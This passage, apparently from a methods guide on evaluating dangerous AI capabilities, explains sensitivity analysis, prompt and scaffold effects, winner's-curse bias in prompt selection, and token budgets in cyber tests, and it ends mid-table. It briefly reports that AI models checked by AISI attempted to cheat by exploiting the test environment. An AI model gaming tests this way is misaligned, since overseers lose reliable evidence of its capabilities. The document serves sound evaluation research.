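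Suppose one row of **A** has the standard prompt, the strict grader and the large budget (0, 0, 1), and the matching row of **B** is (1, 1, 0). These score 54 and 50. The mixed rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which score 68, 58 and 40. Each mixed row differs from the row of **A** in only one factor. This resembles a one-at-a-time test, except that the analyst repeats it from N random starting points instead of one baseline.

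Write f(**A**)ᵥ for the result on row v of **A**, and so on, and let Σ add up the N rows. The Saltelli estimator gives the first-order index, and the Jansen estimator the total-effect index:

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ f(**B**)ᵥ [f(**AB**ᵢ)ᵥ − f(**A**)ᵥ] / V(Y)

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(**A**)ᵥ − f(**AB**ᵢ)ᵥ]² / V(Y)

Jansen's formula is the easier one to understand. Matching rows of **A** and **AB**ᵢ differ only in factor i, so any difference between their results comes from that factor. The formula divides by 2 because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. In the sample row, changing the prompt moves the score from 54 to 68, a difference of 14. Its square is 196, and half of that is 98. Over many rows, these halved squares average 29, and 29/114 is the 25% in the table above.

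Saltelli's formula instead compares matching rows of **B** and **AB**ᵢ, which share only their value for factor i. If their results tend to be high or low together, factor i must be the reason. Subtracting f(**A**)ᵥ, which shares no input values with f(**B**)ᵥ, removes the part of the product that reflects only the average score.

The analyst can calculate the indices for the verdict without further runs by putting ones and zeros into the same formulas in place of scores. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues make this pair of estimators the default in their software. In *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas for the total-effect index under randomly varied conditions. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both at ranking the factors and at estimating the index values.

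The estimates still contain sampling error. It shows when a factor's total-effect index comes out lower than its first-order index, which is impossible in theory but can happen with the usual estimators, as *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, report that estimating one index to within 10% usually takes about 10,000 runs. Quasi-random sequences, which spread the sample more evenly than random sampling does, can sometimes cut that number by a factor of ten. Analysts can attach an error bar to each index by recalculating it many times from randomly resampled rows.

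If threshold crossings are rare, measuring which assumptions move the verdict takes more runs than measuring which ones move the score. By a rule of thumb in Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, an analyst needs about 10,000 random runs to estimate a crossing probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value, even before estimating how much each factor affects the verdict.

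Jansen's formula attributes chance variation between runs to whichever factor the analyst changed. Suppose that a repeat of the three-factor test shifts the score by a standard deviation of 3 points. If every evaluation is a fresh run, the grader's total-effect index for the score rises from about 4% to 11%, although the grader is no more influential than before. To deal with general numerical error, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues recommend comparing every factor with a dummy that has no effect on the output, and the same method works for chance variation. In an AI test, the dummy can be a repeat with identical settings, which would get an index of 7% in this example. Evaluators should take seriously only the factors whose indices are clearly above the dummy's.

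### When to use another method

Sobol' indices work well when there are a moderate number of independent factors and the test is easy to repeat. Several other methods need fewer runs or make weaker assumptions.

| Method | When to choose it | Test runs for six factors |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol' indices from a sample | Some factors are continuous, and the evaluator wants percentages | 4,096 with N = 512 |
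| Morris screening | There are many factors, and most probably don't matter | 70 with ten starting points |
| Monte Carlo filtering | A random sample of runs already exists, and only the verdict matters | None beyond the sample |
| Shapley effects | Factors are correlated | Depends on the method; up to 64 groups of factors to compare |
| Multiverse analysis | Every factor is a choice among a few options | 64 with two options each, 729 with three |
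| Generalizability theory | Several graders mark the same answers, or several prompts set the same tasks | One crossed study |

*Morris screening* starts from a random combination and changes the factors one after another, keeping each change. It then repeats this from other random starting points, usually four to ten in total. With r starting points and k factors, this takes r(k + 1) runs. For each factor, the analyst records the average size of the change in the result, μ\*, and the standard deviation of the changes, σ. In the three-factor test, the improved prompt adds 6 points with a small budget and 14 with a large one, so if every starting point is equally represented, μ\* is 10 and σ is 4. The grader adds 4 points every time, so its σ is zero. A large σ indicates an interaction or a curved response, but doesn't show which. Iooss and Lemaître needed 45 runs to eliminate three of the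 eight inputs to a model of river flooding. For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a full variance-based analysis takes 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris screening.

*Monte Carlo filtering* sorts a random sample of runs into those that crossed and those that didn't, and compares the settings in the two groups. In the three-factor test, every crossing run has the improved prompt, against a third of the others. The budget shows the same split. Half the runs in each group have the lenient grader, so the grader doesn't separate them. There is an exact link to the first-order index for the verdict, through a formula that Monteiro and colleagues give:

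Sᵢ = p/(1 − p) × the variance of (frequency among crossing runs ÷ frequency overall)

The improved prompt is twice as common among crossing runs as overall, and the standard prompt never occurs there. Ratios of 2 and 0 have a variance of 1, and multiplying by p/(1 − p), which is 1/3, gives the same index of 1/3 as before. This method can miss factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a model crosses exactly when the old prompt is paired with the old scaffold or the new prompt with the new one. Each prompt and each scaffold then appears in half the crossing runs and half the others, so filtering on one factor at a time finds no effect, even though the two factors together completely determine the verdict.

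*Shapley effects* are for factors that vary together. An attacker with a large computing budget probably also has a good scaffold, so treating the two as independent gives too much weight to attackers with one and not the other. If the analyst builds the correlation in, Sobol' indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares. Shapley effects, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork, still do. The analyst adds the factors to the explanation one by one, notes how much more of the variance each one explains when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

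Shᵢ = (1/k!) Σ [S(Pᵢ and i) − S(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the group of factors that joined before factor i, S is the share of variance that a group explains, and Σ covers all k! orders. The effects are never negative and add up to 1. For the verdict in the three-factor test, the prompt explains 1/3 of the variance if it joins before the budget and 2/3 if it joins after, so its Shapley effect is 1/2, as is the budget's.

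The drawback of this even division, as Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge, is that a factor with no influence can get a share because it is correlated with one that has some. Suppose that everyone who allows a large budget also uses the lenient grader, and that nobody else does. The grader's Shapley effect on the verdict is then 22%, even though changing the grader would never change a verdict. Shapley effects are therefore a poor guide to which assumption an evaluator should fix. They work better for assumptions about attackers and other facts about the world than for the evaluator's own choices, which the evaluator can usually vary independently.

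*Multiverse analysis* is the most natural method for such choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. In a test on a published study of how often news outlets cover China, six decisions gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, although in some the uncertainty range included zero. Other findings are much less robust. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) ran 3,072 versions of one study, and six matched all four original outcomes. About a third of the versions contradicted at least one outcome, and in another third at least one statistical model could not be fitted. Linde and colleagues want researchers to publish such failures. They also want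 researchers to register their combinations in advance, because choosing which ones to include gives an analyst another way to influence the result.

Rewolinski and colleagues show that a complete multiverse gives Sobol' indices without sampling error. Their method compares groups of runs that differ in a single decision. It can also measure the worst case instead of the average, which may be better where an error could be catastrophic. In the three-factor test, changing the prompt moves the result by at most 14 points and by 10 on average. For incomplete multiverses, their rules have the analyst merge two choices if one fully determines the other. If a choice exists only in some branches, such as a setting that only one scaffold has, the analyst measures its influence in those branches and reports how much of the multiverse they cover. For a multiverse too large to complete, *Approximation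 and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) estimates each decision's influence from a sample.

*Generalizability theory* comes from educational testing, where several examiners may mark the same essays. It applies to *crossed designs*, in which, for example, every grader marks every task. An analysis of variance separates the variation between tasks, the variation between graders, and the remainder, which includes graders disagreeing about particular tasks. These variances then predict how precise a different design would be. For a score averaged over nₜ tasks and n₉ graders:

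Error variance = V(tasks)/nₜ + V(graders)/n₉ + V(remainder)/(nₜ × n₉)

Suppose the three variances, in squared percentage points, are 1,600, 16 and 784. With 100 tasks and one grader, the error variance is 39.8, so the standard error is 6.3 points. Using 400 tasks reduces the standard error to 4.7 points. So does using four graders on the original 100 tasks, which requires no new runs of the model. The calculation assumes that the graders are a sample from a larger pool of equally acceptable ones. If the evaluator is instead choosing between two particular graders, reporting both results is better.

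### Reducing the cost

Suppose an evaluator wants to vary six factors: the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget, the grader, the weights on the tasks and the pass mark. With N = 512, the sampling scheme takes 512 × 8 = 4,096 full evaluations. If each evaluation has 100 tasks at $10 per task, the total cost is about $4.1 million.

That expense is unnecessary if each factor has two options, because there are only 64 combinations and the scheme would run each of them 64 times on average. Running each combination once costs $64,000 and gives the exact indices, apart from noise between runs.

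Re-using transcripts saves much more. Only the prompt and the scaffold require new runs, so the evaluator makes four sets of transcripts, one for each pairing, all at the largest token budget. That costs $4,000. The evaluator cuts these transcripts short to estimate the results at smaller budgets. Each grader marks the stored answers, and the evaluator recalculates the results for different weights and pass marks. Once the marking is complete, a laptop can run all 4,096 evaluations, even if the budget, weights and pass mark vary continuously. Marking by human experts may be expensive, in which case they can mark a random sample of the answers. If the model knows its budget, cutting transcripts short gives only an approximation, because a model that expects to run out of tokens may work differently. A few fresh runs at a small budget would show how much this matters.

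If most factors require new runs, the evaluator can next try a small crossed design. The evaluator chooses two values for each factor, far enough apart to cover the plausible range, and runs the combinations on the same tasks so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for effects of the settings. A well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to estimate each factor's own effect and every interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among four or more factors are negligible.

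The remaining option is to fit an *emulator*, a formula that uses a limited number of runs to predict the score for other settings. Iooss and Lemaître fitted an emulator to 100 runs of their flood model and used it to calculate Sobol' indices. All the indices were within five percentage points of those calculated from the model itself, a calculation that had taken 70 million runs.

Choices in an evaluation may not affect its result as smoothly as rainfall affects a river. Rewolinski and colleagues built a small multiverse in which two decisions each moved the result by 5 points, but only through their interaction, and a third moved it by 4 points on its own. A linear regression assigned the first two decisions no importance. Three standard measures based on random forests, a more flexible kind of model, also ranked the third decision first. On two multiverses from published research, linear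 regression explained 82% and 49% of the variance.

An emulator that fits the score very well can still get the verdict wrong. The best emulator without interactions for the three-factor test explains 96% of the variance in the score, but for the combination of standard prompt, lenient grader and large budget, it predicts 60 when the true score is 58. This error changes that combination's verdict from "not crossed" to "crossed" and raises the grader's total-effect index for the verdict from zero to 27%, the same as the prompt's. Evaluators who use an emulator should therefore have it predict the score and apply the pass mark afterwards, and use their spare runs on combinations with predicted scores close to the pass mark.

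### Do the indices only reflect the chosen ranges?

The indices depend, sometimes heavily, on the ranges and probabilities that the analyst picks. In the three-factor test, raising the probability that attackers have a large budget from 50% to 90% raises the prompt's first-order index for the verdict from 33% to 82% and lowers the budget's to 9%. If the pass mark is lowered from 60 to 55, the score of 58 counts as a crossing, and the grader's index becomes 27%, the same as with the faulty emulator.

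Saltelli and colleagues consider this dependence a requirement for a good method. How much a factor matters to a conclusion depends partly on how uncertain people are about it. If attackers almost certainly have large budgets, the budget is nearly settled, and the remaining uncertainty is about the prompt. A measure of importance that ignored this uncertainty would lead researchers to study questions that already have answers.

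Abuse is a more serious worry. Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get the output they want. A developer could also make an awkward factor look unimportant by giving the other factors very wide ranges. Setting the ranges in advance makes this harder. So does publishing the results of each run, because critics can then easily recalculate the indices with their own probabilities.

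For an analyst's choices, such as the grader, equal weights are only a convention. The list of combinations that cross the threshold does not depend on the weights, so an evaluator should publish it next to the indices. In the three-factor test, the model crosses only with both the improved prompt and the large budget.

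## Prompts, answer formats and agent software

The analyst chooses the prompt and the scaffold, and testing an alternative to either always requires new runs of the model. Researchers have measured how much both affect scores, mostly on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Their estimates of the share of variation that comes from the prompt range from under 3% to about half. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies calculated that share from different totals.

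### Changing only the words

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They introduced typos, split and merged words, padded prompts with spaces or quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

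| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. However, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default.

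Romanou and colleagues then split the variance in right and wrong answers into variation in difficulty between questions and variation between variants of the same question. Variation between variants made up about half the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each variant only once, so these shares also include chance variation between runs and are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt.

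A different prompt can change many of a model's individual answers while its overall score stays the same. Suppose a model solves tasks 1 to 50 of a 100-task test with one prompt, and tasks 26 to 75 with another. It scores 50% both times, but the outcome depends on the prompt for half the tasks, and the prompt accounts for half the variance in outcomes on individual tasks (0.125 out of 0.25).

Messing looked at the overall score instead. He tested 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with every combination of four instruction wordings, three models and three settings for how randomly the model picks its words, repeating each combination eight times. Prompts explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. On the same benchmark, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half the variance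 to their changes. Both results can be right, because answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and because rewording an instruction is a milder change than misspelling half the question.

The formula for several graders in the previous section extends to prompts. In simplified form, for a score averaged over N tasks, P prompts and R repeats:

Error variance = V(tasks)/N + V(prompts)/P + V(tasks × prompts)/(N × P) + V(repeats)/(N × P × R)

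The third term measures how much a prompt's effect varies between tasks. Adding tasks shrinks every term except V(prompts)/P, while adding repeats shrinks only the last. In Messing's simulated budgets for MMLU, asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added questions first, then added prompts once the questions ran out.

Many published error bars nevertheless measure variation across repeated attempts. Messing points out that OpenAI calculated the intervals in its GPT-5 system card by resampling the attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns this can make the intervals too narrow.

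In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) show how much such intervals leave out. They tested 12 models with plain prompting and one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with ten reasoning strategies, running every set-up 30 times on six kinds of task. Shifts that affected a whole run explained only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. Far more of the variance came from particular systems doing well on particular benchmarks and questions. About a quarter remained unexplained. This must come from answers that changed between runs, because the analysis had already accounted for each system's typical result on each question. A system's total score therefore stays similar when the whole test is repeated, even though its answers to individual questions often change. Turning the randomness setting down to zero did not make the runs more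 consistent.

### When the grader can't read the answer

Messing tried a fifth prompt for MMLU, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses reached the length limit before they were complete. He excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. If he had included it and marked the incomplete responses as wrong, the prompts' share of the variance would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

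Public results for coding agents contain similar faults. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) found a run with a reported score of 69.6% whose data file marked every task as failed, and another with a reported score of 52.8% whose file marked 89.8% of tasks as failed. Leaving these two among his 168 runs would have increased the variance he attributed to particular pairings of model and scaffold more than fivefold.

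In a rule-out test, such a fault produces false reassurance, because an answer the marking program cannot read counts as a failure even if an attacker could read it. Evaluators should report unreadable answers separately. If a model scores 44% against a pass mark of 50%, and another 8% of its answers are unreadable, its real success rate could be as high as 52%.

Potatmitis and colleagues found that clearer prompts and better programs for reading answers raised the average score of every strategy but left the spread between runs unchanged. Repeating the runs would not have revealed that the original prompts and programs were lowering scores, because they did so in every run.

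### Scaffolds

Changing the software around a model can affect its results much more than rewording its instructions. In *ReasonBENCH*, GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 0.13 out of 1 when it answered directly and 0.45 with the best strategy, which coordinates several attempts at a solution. That strategy cost dozens of times as much per run, so part of the gain comes from using more computation.

Bulut estimated the scaffold's contribution from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. He used item response theory, which accounts for each task's difficulty, to divide the variance in ability among the model, the scaffold and their pairing. He then repeated the analysis on the runs where models and scaffolds overlap, and on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks for agents.

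| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's share on SWE-bench falls from 38% in the full data to 14% in the overlapping set, where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. Most of the full data can't be used to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have only one model. Suppose model A appears only in scaffold X and scores 70%, while model B appears only in scaffold Y and scores 40%. The 30-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. If model A scored 65% in scaffold Y, most of the gap would have to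 come from the models. Without such overlapping runs, the split depends mostly on the assumptions built into the statistical method.

That set has only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval around its 14% runs from 2% to 39%, so it doesn't rule out the original 38%. Terminal-Bench gives a firmer estimate of 8%, with an interval from 4% to 14%. Every submission to its leaderboard goes through the same testing software and is supposed to include five attempts per task, and many more of its models appear in several scaffolds.

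A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on one model's score. The shares are relative to the differences between models, which are very large on a public leaderboard, whereas a determination concerns a single model. Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench imply that a model that solves a task half the time in an average scaffold would solve it about 62% of the time in a scaffold one standard deviation better. That difference is enough to change a verdict if the pass mark is nearby.

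The best scaffold may also differ from model to model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent built by EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with the same agent, one of its worst results, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. In his own analysis of Terminal-Bench, which covered 17 models in six scaffolds, Messing estimates that pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold typically shifts the score by 3.5 percentage points. The published error bars do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once he allowed for scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

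Results varied more in a smaller study, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved, using the benchmark's names for the scaffolds.

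| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| react | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties for first place in one scaffold and comes last in another. Its score falls from 0.667 with tool-calling to 0.400 with react, a swing of four tasks out of 15. Six tasks went from solved to failed and two went the other way. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 29% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one combination with nothing changed, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference half the size of the largest swing. The same pattern on 45 tasks (18 against 6) would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With 15 tasks, the most suggestive result is that react came last for all three models.

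The same researchers also found a scaffold that hid the models' abilities altogether. In their test of collecting data from an unreliable source, the standard scaffold handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the results. All seven models they compared submitted identical data on one task with this scaffold. When the models had to do that work themselves, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Evaluators who want to compare models should avoid such a scaffold. When testing a model against a capability threshold, they should include it if attackers could build or buy one, because the harm would come from the model and the software together.

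### The best prompt, and how chance flatters it

These studies mostly measure how much scores vary across prompts or scaffolds. A dangerous-capability test needs the highest score an attacker could obtain, because an attacker who finds a good prompt will keep using it. If 19 wordings give a success rate of 30% and one gives 60%, the average is 31.5%, but an attacker who finds the best wording will succeed 60% of the time.

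Robustness studies are also a poor guide to how much a better prompt could raise scores, because they include changes that no attacker would make on purpose, such as misspelling half the words. In *Brittlebench*, the best variant of each kind beat the original wording by an average of only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2 for GPT-5, but none of the changes was an expert's attempt to raise the score.

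How to count the best result depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone breaking into a computer knows whether an attempt worked and can try another prompt if it didn't. In the example of the two prompts that each solve 50 tasks, that person would solve 75 by using both. Evaluators can therefore count a cyber task as solved if any prompt solves it, provided the attacker could make that many attempts. A novice who can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a faulty one has to choose a prompt beforehand, so for that threat evaluators need the score of the best single prompt.

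Picking the prompt with the highest score introduces an error of its own. Every score is part ability and part luck, and the winner of a comparison has usually been lucky. If K prompts are equally good, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of σ, the winner's score will on average be too high by:

Expected excess = c × σ

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives c as about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for sixteen. σ includes only luck that differs between prompts, because an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. If each pair of prompts gives different outcomes on a share q of the n tasks, σ is about √(q/(2n)).

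Suppose a model would solve 45% of tasks in the long run with any of 16 prompt wordings, and the pass mark is 50%. If the test has 60 tasks and any two wordings give different outcomes on a fifth of them, the standard deviation of scores across wordings (σ) is about 4 points. The highest-scoring prompt will then score about 52% on average, and the evaluator will report that the model passed, even though an attacker using that prompt would still solve only 45% of tasks in the long run.

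Hu and Tang measured this effect by having small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of tasks. They compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 16 tasks, two widely used prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

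The remedy is to select prompts on one set of tasks and score the chosen prompt on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this keeps the selection from biasing the score. The separation is needed even though prompting doesn't train the model. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

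The score on the unused tasks is a fair estimate of how well the chosen prompt performs, but on average it is lower than the best prompt would score. The selection may have missed the best prompt on the list, and attackers may think of others.

With a single split, the result depends on which tasks happen to land in which set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats the split many times, averages the results and calculates an error bar that includes the uncertainty from selection. The method weights shortlisted prompts according to their scores, but at the default setting the weights are nearly equal: prompts that score 60% and 40% get weights of 55% and 45%. This is too close to an average for a dangerous-capability test, so evaluators should use a setting that puts almost all the weight on the best prompt.

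### Which results carry over to dangerous capabilities

All the measurements above come from ordinary benchmarks. The bias from picking the highest score applies fully to dangerous-capability tests too, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the tasks are about, and it is larger when there are few tasks. The scaffold results from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench probably apply fairly well to cyber tests, where agents also use tools over many steps.

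The figures for how much prompt wording changes scores apply least well to dangerous-capability tests. They come largely from multiple-choice questions and from models weaker than those now near a threshold. Models also rarely refuse ordinary questions, but they may refuse a request for help with a weapon in one wording and answer it in another. Testing a version of the model without safety training removes most of these refusals, but evaluators still have to measure how much wording changes scores on their own tests.

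### A procedure for choosing and reporting prompts

Suppose a cyber test has 100 tasks, and each attempt costs $10.

1. **Fix what may vary.** Messing requires that all variants keep the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Evaluators should treat a change in any of these as a separate factor.
2. **Run a pilot.** Five wordings on 30 tasks, with two repeats, cost $3,000. The pilot shows whether the grader can read the answers and gives rough values for the terms in the error formula. It can't show that no excellent prompt exists, because five random wordings have a 59% chance of missing the best tenth of the pool.
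3. **Draw about 20 wordings at random from a larger pool.** People with different backgrounds should write the pool, with help from language models. Twenty draws have an 88% chance of including at least one wording from the best tenth, compared with 65% for ten. Evaluators should add any prompts that specialists have tuned by hand and label them as such.
4. **Select on half the tasks.** The evaluator puts near-duplicate tasks in the same half, tries all 20 wordings on 50 tasks in one scaffold, and then tries the best three in two other scaffolds. This takes 1,300 attempts. A wording that works only in one of the other scaffolds may drop out too early, so each scaffold's developers should be able to nominate one.
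5. **Score the winning combination on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.** The whole procedure costs at most $27,000, not counting the pilot and any extra prompts. The average of the two scores uses all 100 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 points. If it falls within 10 points of the pass mark, the evaluator needs more tasks before more prompts.

The evaluator should publish the score on the unused tasks, with its error bar, alongside the score used for selection, so readers can see how much of the apparent gain was luck. The evaluator should also list every wording and scaffold tried, including those that failed, and give the average score, the share of unreadable answers and the verdict for each combination. For tasks where an attacker would recognise success, the report should add the share of tasks that at least one combination solved and the number of attempts it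 took.

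## Elicitation effort and computing budget

Even with a good prompt and scaffold, evaluators have to decide when to stop the model. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a hacking task gets the same score as one that couldn't finish it with any number of tokens.

Suppose evaluators let every attempt run for up to 50 million tokens and record when it first succeeds. They can then calculate the score at any smaller budget as the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. An attempt that succeeds within 10 million tokens also counts as a success at 20 million, so the score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at every larger one. While the score is still rising with the budget, evaluators know that a larger budget would give a higher score, but not how much higher.

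In the made-up cyber test from earlier, the model scored 44% against a pass mark of 50%, and doubling the token budget added 5 points. If each further doubling adds another 5 points, the model reaches the pass mark after 6/5 = 1.2 doublings, or at 2.3 times the original budget. The verdict "not crossed" then holds only for attackers who use a smaller budget than that.

The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the task. Someone also has to be able to recognise a correct answer when the model produces it, because a model that keeps working may replace that answer with a wrong one.

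### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments run with the security company Irregular. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at narrow cyber tasks, which test specific skills in isolation. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI had enough runs to show this pattern but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

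Longer attacks need larger token budgets. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. Its average progress was still rising at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published a few months later, reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it. However, the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack doesn't establish that a model could take over a well-defended network.

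AISI researchers then tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit any number of answers. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

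| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

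The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains also depend on the starting point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but most of that improvement came below the usual limits.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, although the limit was hundreds of times higher. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted only the best, the share of answers better than the study's median rose from 50% to 78%. As with the choice of prompts, only someone who can recognise the best answer can get this gain.

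Splitting the budget added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation based on two sets of agent tasks. A model needs a fairly similar number of tokens each time it succeeds at a given task, so attempts that stop well short of that number nearly always fail, however many there are. The overall success rate rises smoothly with the budget because each increase allows the model to complete a few more tasks.

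Agents generally need more tokens to complete longer tasks. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The two rose together, with a lot of scatter. A test with a fixed token budget is therefore most likely to miss success on long tasks, which are the main concern of thresholds for autonomous attacks.

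Extra compute seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. That may favour attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of investigating attacks as a defender. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined.

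### Budgets and the speed of progress

Newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI fitted a trend to the length of cyber tasks that the best models of the previous year could complete. The trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. According to The Decoder, a news site that covered the study, task length doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller. At the midpoints of those ranges, a threshold three doublings away would be reached in about four and a half months with the larger budget and nearly eight with the smaller. A developer that schedules its next assessment from the slower trend could easily run it too late.

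AISI knew that the smaller budget held scores down. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without a limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could manage. A low, constant budget is reasonable for tracking a trend, but comparing the resulting figure with a capability threshold is a mistake, because attackers don't have to keep to the limit.

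### A worked example

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, here 80%. AISI estimates horizons by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. For the best models of mid-2026, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer has set its threshold at 8 hours. To find the budget at which the verdict changes, assume that the horizon H is proportional to some power α of the budget B, in millions of tokens:

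H = 2 × (B / 2.5)^α

The second point gives the exponent:

α = ln(14 / 2) / ln(50 / 2.5) ≈ 0.65

Each doubling of the budget then multiplies the horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.6. The horizon reaches 8 hours when B = 2.5 × (8 / 2)^(1/0.65), which is about 21 million tokens.

| Budget (million tokens) | Horizon (hours) | Verdict at an 8-hour threshold |
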